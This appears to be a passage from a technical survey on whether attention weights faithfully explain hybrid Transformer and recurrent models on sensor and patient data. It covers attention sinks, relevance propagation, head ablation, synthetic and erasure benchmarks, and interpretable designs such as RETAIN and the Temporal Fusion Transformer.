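The same thing can happen with sensor or patient data. *FLUID* (2026), which describes a model for irregular time series, warns that early observations can collect attention regardless of their importance. High attention to the first hour on a patient's heatmap may therefore be a sink. Designers can't solve this by deleting the first column, because the sink may be elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position in an image generator was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time. Intervening on that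 model's sinks did not reduce image quality, whereas Cunningham and Muça Cirone damaged Llama's predictions by shrinking its first token's vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) argues that sinks arise in different ways in different architectures, so results from one model may not apply to another.

The most effective fix so far gives each head another way to add nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output $Y$ of each head by a gate:

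$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $X$ is the current step's hidden state, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of where its attention weights fall. With the gates, the average share of attention on the first token dropped from 46.7% to 4.8%, the models predicted text slightly better, and running time rose by less than 2%. *FLUID* also has a gate for this purpose, but it lowered the attention on early observations only from 0.255 to 0.249.

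Sinks are particularly bad for rollout. In a language model the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Suppose every layer gave it 46.7% of the attention. Rollout halves that, so about 23% of the remaining weight would move to the first token at each layer. After 12 layers it would have 96% of the total, even if its value vectors were zero in every layer. At 4.8% per layer it would have about 25%. Gates also cause a problem, because a weight of 0.9 has very little effect in a head whose gate is at 0.01, and neither a heatmap nor rollout shows the gate.

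### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from the output and takes in all the parts that rollout omits. It starts with the model's output score, calls it relevance, and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. In an ordinary linear layer, where input $x_i$ adds $x_iW_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the rule is

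$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kW_{kj}}\,R_j$$

with a small constant added to keep the denominator away from zero. If a unit's total of 10 consists of 6 from one input and 4 from another, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. The relevances at each layer should still add up to the output score.

Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors. For the three-hour hospital model, which has a single attention layer and a linear readout, this gives 0.06, −0.6 and 0.5, the same contributions as weight times score. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) assigns half the relevance to the weights and passes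 it back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

You et al. tested both on BERT with short and long film reviews. They compared each explanation with leave-one-out, then deleted words in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. The erasure score is the gap between the two deletion results, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short / long reviews | Erasure score, short / long reviews |
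|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.12 / −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 / 1 | 0.78 / 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on short reviews but hardly changed it on long ones. You et al. found that most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. They blame the softmax rule, which relies on a linear approximation and can go wrong when the weights are nearly equal.

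The last row of the table is a reason for some caution about using leave-one-out as a standard. On long reviews, leave-one-out got less than half the erasure score of either form of LRP, probably because long reviews make the same point several times, so deleting one word changes little. A low correlation between LRP and leave-one-out on such texts may therefore be due to weaknesses in leave-one-out as much as in LRP.

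Treating the weights as constants gives no relevance to an input that matters only because it draws attention towards other steps. Jain and Wallace omitted the same effect when they cut the gradient at the attention layer. Dividing relevance between multiplied quantities instead makes the result depend on how the program groups the multiplications, even though the function is the same. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. Halving relevance at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases.

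*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) addresses another gap. A Transformer needs extra numbers, called positional encodings, to represent the order of the steps. Earlier LRP rules ignored them, so some relevance was lost. The new version assigns relevance to pairs of token and position. This could matter a good deal for patient data, since a reading may be alarming mainly because of when it occurred.

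### Carrying relevance back through the encoder

In a hybrid model, LRP can continue past the first attention layer to the raw readings. A convolution is a weighted sum, so LRP's rule for linear layers applies unchanged. In Abdullah's jet-engine model, a first-layer filter covers three cycles of 17 variables, and LRP divides the filter's relevance among those 51 values in proportion to what each added. A reading's total relevance is the sum of its shares from all the filters and positions that covered it. This gives a relevance value for every sensor at every cycle, which attention weights cannot provide.

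For a recurrent encoder, the relevance goes back one step at a time. The earlier three-step encoder keeps 90% of its previous state and has attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If all three inputs are 1, the hidden states are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and attention gives them relevances of 0.1, 0.38 and 1.897. Of the third state's 2.71, 1 came from the new input and 1.71 from the old state. The third input therefore gets 0.7 of the relevance, and the other 1.197 goes back to the second state, bringing its total to 1.577. Dividing that in the same way gives 0.83 to the second input and 0.747 to the first state. Added to the first state's own 0.1, this gives the first input 0.847. These three relevances equal the inputs' coefficients, which the attention weights did not show.

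In an LSTM, gates that depend on the input set the share of the old state kept at each step, instead of a fixed 90%. The simplest approach treats the gates as constants, as CP-LRP does with attention weights. It has the same drawback, since a reading gets no credit for opening or closing a gate. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes software that passes relevance back through the record of operations that deep-learning libraries already keep for training. The software doesn't need a separate program for each architecture, which should suit hybrids.

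*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to a forecasting model in a single backward pass, multiplying the input by a modified gradient. An input of zero therefore always gets zero relevance, even if that input is informative. In the jet-engine data, zero is a sensor's lowest value in training, and an unusually low pressure could be the most informative reading in the window.

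### Disabling single heads

All these methods aim to identify which inputs mattered. Researchers can also test which parts of the model mattered by disabling one attention head and measuring the change in the output. This helps them decide whether a head's attention map is worth examining. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that heads with large attention weights were sometimes dispensable, while heads with lower average weights that responded to rare words were essential.

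Head ablation is easy to implement incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that tried to disable a head by setting part of the attention layer's output to zero. The output projection has already mixed the heads by that point, so the code removed part of every head's contribution instead. In GPT-2, which has 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.06 with those measured by disabling each head before the projection, and the two sets of five most important heads did not overlap.

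Huang's model correctly completed repeated four-word sequences 99.5% of the time. Accuracy that high may not reveal a loss of confidence, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right word instead. Disabling one of the top five heads typically cut that probability by about a third on new examples, far more than disabling a random head did. But the evidence that these heads were specific to the copying task was weak, and weaker still in a larger run. Setting a head's output to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over the dataset reduces that problem.

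A head can matter even if disabling it has little effect, because other heads may do the same job. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled four heads in a trained Transformer. Disabling them one at a time lowered accuracy on a test task from 84% to between 60% and 83%. Disabling all four lowered it to 15%, while disabling four other heads from the same layer had no noticeable effect. Heads can also work against one another. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), disabling the six heads that contributed most to a classifier's positive decisions lowered F1 by only 0.014. The classifier missed 257 more positive cases but correctly classified 50 more negative ones.

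### Cross-attention between data sources

A model that combines several sources, such as a patient's vital signs and the nurses' notes, often uses cross-attention, where the queries come from one source and the keys and values come from another. If the queries come from the vital signs, each hour of vital signs has a row of weights over the words in the notes that sums to 1.

These weights show how the model divided its attention within the notes, but not how much the notes mattered compared with the vital signs. Suppose an hour's own state adds 5 to the alarm score through the residual connection, and two words in the notes have scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so they add 0.11. The heatmap would highlight the first word strongly, although the notes made almost no difference. To check, a hospital could swap in another patient's notes and see whether the alarm changes.

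Attention weights don't always refer to parts of the input. Ahmad and Zafar (2026), in *Deep Discriminative Feature Fusion of Convolutional and Attention-Based Recurrent Representations*, detect stress by sending the same heart recording through a convolutional network and a recurrent network with attention, then combining the two sets of learned features with cross-attention in both directions. The cross-attention improved accuracy, but its weights connect features, so they can't be traced to a particular heartbeat.

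The best test of cross-attention in a hybrid comes from speech recognition and translation. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, studied models that process audio with convolutions and self-attention, then use cross-attention to connect the text being written to the processed audio. They measured the audio's influence on the output by masking random parts of the audio 20,000 times. Averaged over layers, the correlation between the weights and the influence of the original audio was 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the model, language and task. The correlation with the influence of the processed audio, to which the weights apply, was 0.52 to 0.75.

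Papi and colleagues describe such correlations as capturing about half of the relevance. This overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance. The correlation also varies by layer. In their English model, the correlation with the original audio was 0.11 for the first cross-attention layer and 0.59 for the last. Mixing in the encoder explains some of the shortfall, but the gap that remains for the processed audio must have other causes.

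In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed explanations of models that use several sources of data. They found that attention was the most common basis for these explanations, even though it often missed interactions between the sources. Relevance propagation is a possible alternative. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes how Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended it to cross-attention. With the attention weights held constant, LRP would divide the hospital model's score of 5.11 into 5 for the vital signs and 0.11 for the notes.

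## Tests of attention on sensor and patient data

Most of the evidence so far comes from text, but the alarms and forecasts of hybrid decision models usually depend on measurements over time, which differ from text in ways that affect any test. Neighbouring readings are often nearly equal, so a model that loses one can use the next. Each time step contains many variables, whereas a word is a single item. A reader can also see at a glance that the word "waste" should matter in a film review, but nobody can do the same for one hour in 48 hours of blood pressure, lactate and oxygen readings.

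Researchers therefore often rely on expert knowledge. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* compares the features that are important in models that predict deaths with those in SAPS-II, a severity score doctors use, and lists the lack of known correct answers as a limitation. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that clinical papers commonly mistake attention weights for importance scores. But soon afterwards they write that the attention in an LSTM-Transformer hybrid identified which earlier drug infusion steps "most influenced" the model's estimate of how deeply a patient was anaesthetised.

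### Planting the answer in the data

A synthetic benchmark lets researchers check an explanation against a known correct answer. They generate artificial records and add a pattern at a known place, making that pattern the only difference between the classes. A model that classifies new records accurately is presumably using the pattern, so a good explanation should highlight it.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 such datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each record was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. The background values came from one of seven processes, from plain noise to series in which each value depends on earlier ones. In most datasets, they then added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block could be in the middle of the grid, move from record to record, or cover only a few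 steps or a few variables.

They trained an LSTM, an LSTM that attends to its inputs, a convolutional network for sequences and a Transformer, and reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy. They applied ten explanation methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, several forms of leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values. The ten did not include raw attention weights, so the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about attention.

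The scores were precision, the share of highlighted cells that belong to the planted pattern, and recall, the share of the pattern that is highlighted. If a heatmap highlights 40 cells and 30 of them lie in a planted block of 100, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.30. Ismail and colleagues weighted both scores by how strongly the explanation highlighted each cell, because a few cells often accounted for most of the total highlighting.

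The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of explanation method. For the LSTM, masking the highlighted cells lowered accuracy about as fast as masking random ones, which suggests that highlights may also be unreliable in hybrids with an LSTM encoder.

Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable at those steps. They did much better when an ordinary image network processed the grid as a picture, or when the sequence network received a single variable. The problem arose when the sequence network processed several variables over time, and Ismail and colleagues call the mathematical reason an open question.

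A heatmap with one attention weight per time step highlights all the variables in a step equally. If only one of the 17 variables in a jet-engine cycle contains the warning sign, a heatmap that highlights the right cycle has a precision of only 1/17, or about 6%.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-step repair that works on top of any explanation method. The first step masks all the variables at time $t$, computes the explanation again and adds up how much it changed:

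$$\Delta_t=\sum_{i,s}\big|R_{i,s}(X)-R_{i,s}(X_{\setminus t})\big|$$

Here $R_{i,s}$ is the original method's value for variable $i$ at time $s$, and $X_{\setminus t}$ is the record with time $t$ masked. For each time whose $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the second step masks each variable in turn and measures the change in the same way. The final value for a cell is its time score multiplied by its variable score.

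With gradients on the convolutional network, the repair raised the combined precision and recall score from 0.33 to 0.40 for a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a moving one. These gains are useful but modest, and they take a lot of computation. If ten of the 50 steps pass the threshold, the method must compute 550 extra explanations for one record.

### What newer benchmarks have added

Later benchmarks show that one score is not enough to judge an explanation. In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), a form of leave-one-out was tested on a task with rare informative observations. Everything it highlighted was correct, a precision of 1.00, but it found only 13% of the informative observations, a recall of 0.13. Dynamask, the method from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), learns a value between 0 and 1 for every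 variable at every time. On a task with rare informative times, it had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.67, but recall fell to 0.51 when the records came from different groups. *TimeSAE* (2026) also scores explanations on data unlike the training data, such as records with another time resolution or from other athletes.

The software in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates the records, stores the location of each pattern and computes the scores, so researchers no longer have to build each test from scratch. Baer also warns about shortcuts, accidental differences between the classes that a model can use instead of the pattern. For example, if a researcher rescales every record to the same variance after planting a pattern, a strong pattern shrinks the noise around it, and a model can then identify the class from the noise alone.

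Even without a shortcut, the planted location marks where the signal is in the data, and the model may need only part of that signal. To detect a sudden rise in level, for example, it could use just the moment of the rise, and a faithful explanation would then have low recall. Low precision is more worrying, because an accurate model is unlikely to depend on cells that contain no information.

*Why Attention Fails* (2025) tested attention on artificial series containing events, where predicting the next event required information from the latest one. PatchTST, a Transformer for forecasting, did not focus its attention on the events. But it had not learned the rule linking them either, so its attention may still have been a fair guide to how it made its predictions.

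### Altered records that resemble no real one

Real records have no planted answer, so most researchers use erasure tests instead. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked whether the two kinds of test agree. They planted a pulse, a wave, a trend or a shift in level in noisy series of 150 steps, and made it stronger or longer in one class. They trained two convolutional networks, explained the networks' decisions with three methods, and scored every explanation by its overlap with the planted pattern and by erasure. As in the tests of LRP, the erasure score was the model's average confidence when the lowest-ranked steps were removed first, minus its average when the highest-ranked steps were removed first.

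The two kinds of test often gave conflicting results. Overlap scores were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while erasure scores were better for the other class in six. Across datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues similarly found that the methods whose highlighted cells lowered accuracy fastest when erased mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

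Erasure scores depend partly on the value that replaces the erased steps. In a test on one network and one dataset of trends, Baer and colleagues found that integrated gradients scored 0.18 and 0.33 for the two classes when they replaced steps with random noise, but −0.01 and 0.72 for the same heatmaps when they used zeros.

Both classes in these datasets contained a pattern, so a record without one belonged to neither, but the network still had to assign it to a class. The same group's *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) suggests that a classifier may associate a value such as zero with one class. If a network assigns blank records to class 1, erasing evidence will hardly lower its confidence in class 1, even if the ranking is good. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more generally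 that a classifier's outputs are unreliable when altered records no longer resemble real data.

Suppose that a patient's blood pressure has fallen to 50 and stays there, and a test replaces the reading at hour 28 with the average of 80. The pressure then jumps by 30 points and drops back an hour later. A convolution that spans three hours may respond to the jump, and the test would count that response as the influence of hour 28. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) warns that changing even one step can break the dependence between neighbouring readings.

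Researchers have tried several other replacements. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) uses the average of the data at the same point in time, which helps when readings follow a daily or seasonal pattern. A value from another patient is realistic on its own but may not fit the readings around it. Ismail and colleagues drew new values from the process that had generated the background, which is possible only with synthetic data. They argued that this keeps the altered records within the original distribution, but a block with half its cells erased would still be unlike any block in the model's training data.

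Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, measure how much one observation contributes to the shift in a model's predicted probabilities, compared with a counterfactual in which the other features are unobserved. A related option is to replace a reading with a plausible value drawn from a second model that has learned how readings depend on one another. This keeps the altered record realistic, but if hours 27 and 29 largely determine hour 28, the new value will be close to the old one and the effect will be small, even if the decision model relies heavily on hour 28. The test therefore measures only what a reading adds to the rest of the record, unlike replacement with an average, which measures the effect of making the reading ordinary.

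Removing attention weights instead of readings may also produce combinations that never occurred in training. In an example from *CVTA*, a model forecasts a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The latest creatinine value received 84% of the attention, and the top three variables received 91%. Removing those three and rescaling the rest would multiply the remaining weights by 11.

In *CVTA*'s removal test, the error also grew much more for some variables than for others, about 130-fold for oxygen saturation but only 43% for a liver enzyme. The test did not remove three random variables for comparison. It also did not remove a variable's own latest value by itself, and losing that value might account for much of the increase in error. *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (2023) offers more favourable evidence, since models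 often performed as well without the data points that received little attention. It concludes that attention often gives at least a rough estimate of importance.

### A sepsis model with two explanations

*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with attention in a hybrid model. The task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, up to six hours ahead. The data were hourly records of 40 variables from 40,336 intensive-care patients. The best model applied convolutions to a 48-hour window, split the result into 12 four-hour patches, and passed them through two Transformer blocks with four attention heads each.

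The model detected 75% of sepsis cases, and about one in three of its alarms was correct. Its F1 was 0.454. These figures need some caution because they don't match the reported accuracy of 88%. If about 15% of cases were positive, as the paper reports, the stated precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 74%.

SHAP and attention agreed most closely on heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. SHAP also ranked glucose and white blood cell count highly, while attention gave moderate weight to breathing rate and temperature, which SHAP ranked lower. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues think attention gave more weight to vital signs because they are recorded often, which gives the model detailed data on how they change over time. Laboratory tests are less frequent, but one abnormal result can change the risk score greatly. This explanation is plausible, but they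 did not test it, for example by deleting three of every four heart-rate readings to see whether attention to heart rate fell.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the paper describes each token in two incompatible ways, as a four-hour patch of the whole record and as a single clinical variable. If the tokens are 12 blocks of time, their weights can't show how much attention heart rate received. The published attention scores also cover only six of the model's 40 variables, yet they sum to 1. Heart rate has the highest score, 0.214, compared with 0.167 for an equal split among the six. All four variables on which the methods agreed are well-known signs of sepsis, so the agreement mainly makes the explanations plausible.

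The researchers also measured how much each part of the model contributed.

| Version of the model | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.454 | |
| Without Transformer blocks | 0.442 | −0.012 |
| Without convolutions | 0.440 | −0.014 |
| Without structured record features | 0.434 | −0.020 |
| Without the sequence over time | 0.430 | −0.024 |

The confidence interval for the complete model runs from 0.435 to 0.475, so the loss from removing the Transformer blocks is well within the uncertainty. The task evidently requires very little attention. The complete model may still use its attention layers, because a model trained without them can learn another way to do the task, as the models with equal weights did on text. But a heatmap from those layers is unlikely to show the main reason for an alarm.

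### Stable heatmaps

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues also trained the model on different portions of the data and on different intensive-care units. The SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 across these versions, and the attention patterns over time had an alignment of 0.88. The researchers take this consistency as evidence that the model's reasoning is robust.

Stability is desirable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. If five training runs all produced the three-step encoder from earlier, with the same attention weights, their heatmaps would be identical, and each would rank the inputs backwards. An attention sink on the first hour would also produce very stable heatmaps, as would a program that always highlighted the latest hour without using the model.

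High agreement is also easier to reach than it may seem, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share 75% of their records. Averaging over many patients also removes most of the differences that an individual explanation is supposed to show. The sepsis paper reports an attention alignment of 0.85 for its hybrid of convolutions and an LSTM, although it describes no attention layer in that model.

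Unstable heatmaps don't prove unfaithfulness either. Two models can reach the same accuracy with different evidence, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

### A model that attended to the doctors' decisions

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, trained LSTMs on up to 14 days of intensive-care data to predict sepsis, heart attacks and the use of vancomycin, an antibiotic. The data covered 56,841 stays and up to 225 variables. Unlike most hybrids, these models applied attention before the LSTM, directly to the inputs:

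$$a_k=\mathrm{softmax}(W_kx_k),\qquad y_k=a_k\odot x_k$$

Here $x_k$ contains the 14 daily values of variable $k$, and the LSTM receives the weighted values $y_k$. Each weight therefore applies to a known reading before an encoder can mix that reading with others.

For a patient with a heart attack, the model attended to nitroglycerin, a treatment for heart attacks. For a patient with sepsis, it attended to the antibiotic ceftriaxone in the days before. Before another patient received vancomycin, it attended to a different antibiotic and a drug that raises blood pressure. Kaji and colleagues had removed vancomycin from that model's inputs, but other treatments still revealed what the doctors suspected. They concluded that a model based mainly on such inputs would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them".

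Relying on antibiotics would be a flaw in the model, since an early warning has little value after the doctor has started treatment. There is some reason to think the heatmap showed this flaw faithfully. Patients counted as septic only if their records also contained a code for infection, so antibiotics were bound to be strong clues. If the model did use them, the heatmap revealed a problem that the accuracy figures did not show. A plausibility check would probably have missed it, because doctors expect to find antibiotics in the record of a patient with sepsis.

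The weights do not show which variables mattered most, because the softmax runs over the 14 days separately for each variable. Every variable's weights therefore sum to 1, even if the variable is useless. A high weight on ceftriaxone for day 3 means that day 3 stood out among the days for ceftriaxone, not that ceftriaxone mattered more than temperature. Kaji and colleagues nevertheless pick each day's top variable by comparing weights across variables. They acknowledge that the weights also do not show whether a drug raised or lowered the risk.

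Two experiments could settle the matter. In the first, researchers would change the record to show that the patient had not received ceftriaxone and check whether the predicted risk falls. In the second, they would train the model without any drug variables and measure how much accuracy it loses.

### Testing a new model

Suppose a hospital has a hybrid model with 48 hourly steps and wants to show its attention weights beside each alarm. The evidence above suggests the following procedure.

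1. Write down the claim and the pass mark before looking at any results. For example, replacing the five hours with the most attention should lower the alarm score at least twice as much as replacing five random hours.

2. Find out what each weight applies to. Change one reading at a time and record which hidden states change. If the weights belong to four-hour patches, the heatmap should show four-hour patches, and nobody should convert them into scores for single variables.

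3. Train the same design with equal attention weights, and train the original design from several random starting points, to learn whether the task needs attention and how much the heatmaps vary by chance.

4. Plant a pattern at random places in realistic background records, train the same design on them, and measure precision and recall. Compare attention with a random ranking and with one that simply puts the latest hours first. To check for shortcuts, train another model on the same records with the planted window cut out. If it does better than chance, the benchmark is faulty.

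5. Run an erasure test on the real model with patients it has not met in training. Compare the attention ranking with random order, latest hours first, weight times gradient, and leave-one-out. The latest-first ranking is an important control because attention often falls on recent steps anyway. If it does as well as attention, the heatmap adds nothing to a rule that needs no model.

6. Repeat the erasure test with at least two kinds of replacement, such as the average for that hour and a value from a similar patient. Then train a simple classifier to tell the altered records from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the erasure results deserve little trust. If attention wins with one replacement and loses with the other, the test has not settled the matter.

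7. Report alarms and non-alarms separately, and record whether each highlighted hour raised or lowered the score. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole patients, because several predictions for the same patient are not independent.

8. Train the model once more with the outcomes shuffled among patients. Ismail and colleagues cite earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues that used this kind of check. If the heatmaps look much the same as before, they reflect the data or the design of the network more than anything the model learned about sepsis.

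9. Remove the variables that record staff decisions, such as drugs and test orders, and train again. A large loss of accuracy means that the model depends on what the staff already suspect, and the hospital should deal with that before it worries about the heatmap.

The hospital should repeat steps 5 to 7 whenever it retrains the model, because the new version may base equally accurate alarms on different evidence.

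## Models designed so that their weights explain more

When a heatmap fails tests of how well it explains a model's decisions, a designer can replace the explanation or the model. Since 2016, several groups have built new models whose weights more closely reflect the inputs' influence. Each design guarantees an exact property of its weights, but that property is usually narrower than users would assume from the heatmap.

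### RETAIN: recurrence in the weights only

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) uses recurrent networks to compute the attention weights, while the inputs themselves reach the output by a nearly linear path. The usual hybrid instead mixes the inputs in a recurrent encoder and then computes the weights with a small network.

The model works on medical records, in which each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Let $x_{j,k}$ be 1 if code $k$ appears in visit $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each code has a learned vector $E_k$, and a visit's vector is the sum of its codes' vectors:

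$$v_j=\sum_k x_{j,k}E_k$$

Two recurrent networks process these visit vectors from the latest visit to the earliest. One produces an ordinary attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which scales each entry of $v_j$ separately. For a single risk score, before the model converts it to a probability,

$$f=b+w^{\top}\sum_j\alpha_j\,(\beta_j\odot v_j)$$

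Substituting the first equation into the second and moving the sums outside gives

$$f=b+\sum_j\sum_k x_{j,k}\,\alpha_j\,w^{\top}(\beta_j\odot E_k)$$

The term for visit $j$ and code $k$ is that code's contribution to the score. Each contribution has a sign and refers to one code at one visit, and the contributions and the constant $b$ add up exactly to the score. The weight $\alpha_j$ alone has none of these properties. A visit with a large $\alpha_j$ can contribute almost nothing if $\beta_j$ is close to zero, although Choi and colleagues suggest using the largest $\alpha_j$ to find the influential visits.

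To work a small case, suppose each code's vector is a single number and $b=-3$.

| Code | Visit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $w\times E$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Heart valve disease | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 |

The score is −1.35, a risk of 21%. Suppose a doctor adds a heart drug at visit 2, with $w\times E=-0.5$. The recurrent networks also receive the drug code, and suppose this lowers $\beta_2$ from 0.5 to 0.3. The drug's contribution is 0.8 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.12, but the score falls by 0.76, to −2.11, and the risk falls to 11%. The other 0.64 is a reduction in valve disease's contribution, so the drug's calculated contribution is less than a sixth of its effect.

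The derivative shows the gap in general:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{j,k}}=\alpha_j\,w^{\top}(\beta_j\odot E_k)+\sum_i w^{\top}\!\left(\frac{\partial(\alpha_i\beta_i)}{\partial x_{j,k}}\odot v_i\right)$$

The contribution formula keeps the first term and drops the second, which is the effect of an input on the weights.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the formula with one patient, who had skin complaints for some time, then heart problems, and finally heart failure. The model gave a risk of 24.7%, mostly from the recent heart codes. Adding two drugs for an irregular heartbeat to the patient's record lowered the risk to 21.7% and shrank the contributions of valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit, much as in the small case.

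They also reversed the order of the visits, and the risk fell to 9.0%. Reversing the order doesn't change any visit's vector, so the entire fall came from changes in the weights, which the formula treats as fixed. One patient is very little evidence. It would be easy to run a better check by deleting each code in turn, rerunning the model and comparing the change with the code's contribution.

### Scoring each step before adding

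RETAIN's contributions add up because its readout is linear. Additive pooling gets the same result with a non-linear readout $g$ by swapping the order of two operations:

$$\text{ordinary: } f=g\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)\qquad\text{additive: } f=\sum_t\alpha_t\,g(h_t)$$

(Despite the similar name, this is separate from additive attention, which is a way of computing the weights.)

In Abdullah's jet-engine model, $g$ would be the layers that turn the context vector into a forecast. They would instead produce a forecast from each of the 30 hidden states, and the model's output would be the weighted average of these forecasts. If the forecast for the state at cycle 28 were 40 remaining cycles and its weight were 0.3, it would contribute exactly 12 cycles to the output. The removal formula for linear readouts would also hold exactly, with $g(h_t)$ as each step's score.

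The drawback is that the readout can no longer combine evidence from different steps. Suppose a hidden state has one number for fever and one for low blood pressure, and $g$ multiplies them. A patient has a fever in hour 1, with state (2, 0), and low blood pressure in hour 2, with state (0, 2). With equal weights, the ordinary model computes the context vector (1, 1) and outputs 1. The additive model applies $g$ to each hour separately, gets 0 both times, and outputs 0. It could detect the combination only if the encoder put both signs into one hidden state, but then that state's term in the sum would depend on both hours.

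Without a mixing encoder, each score belongs to one input, but the softmax still links the steps because every weight depends on all the attention scores. A designer can break that link by giving each step its own gate between 0 and 1:

$$f=b+\sum_t\sigma(e(x_t))\,g(x_t)$$

Each part now depends on only one input. If the reference value contributes nothing, an input's part, leave-one-out effect and Shapley value are equal. This is a strong guarantee, but such a model cannot learn, for example, that a fever matters more when blood pressure is low an hour later.

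### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, kept the mixing encoder and added a second kind of weight. Their hybrid forecasts several steps ahead, and its first stage weights the variables. A small network turns each variable $j$ at time $t$ into a vector $\tilde\xi_t^{(j)}$. Another network takes all the variables at that time and produces softmax weights $v_t^{(j)}$, one per variable:

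$$\tilde\xi_t=\sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde\xi_t^{(j)}$$

This happens before any mixing over time, so a selection weight applies to one variable at one moment. That is a clear improvement on a heatmap with one cell per time step. The weights still have no sign, and they are relative. Separate networks weight the fixed facts, the past readings and the inputs known in advance, and the weights within each group sum to 1. In the data on electricity use, the customer's identity was the only fixed fact, so its weight was 1.000 and would have been even if the identity were useless.

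The selected inputs then go through an LSTM and one layer of attention. Standard attention heads each multiply their own value vectors, so an average of their weights describes none of them. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gives each of its $H$ heads separate queries and keys but makes them share the values:

$$\text{output}=\Big(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\Big)V\,W_V\,W_H$$

Here $A_h$ holds the weights of head $h$, and $W_V$ and $W_H$ are learned matrices. The average of the heads' weights now multiplies the values. If two heads weight a step at 0.9 and 0.1, the effect is the same as one head weighting it at 0.5.

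The LSTM between the selection and attention stages again mixes information from different days. Attention applies to the LSTM's outputs, so a large weight on last Tuesday may reflect information from the previous weekend. Multiplying Tuesday's attention weight by Tuesday's selection weights to find which reading mattered would therefore be a mistake.

One path also carries the selected inputs past the LSTM, another carries each step's state past the attention layer, and a third bypasses the whole attention block. Learned gates set how much each block adds. Lim and colleagues included the gates so that the network could become simpler when a task didn't need the extra components. But if the gate after the attention block is nearly closed, the forecast comes almost entirely from the LSTM, and the attention map looks no different.

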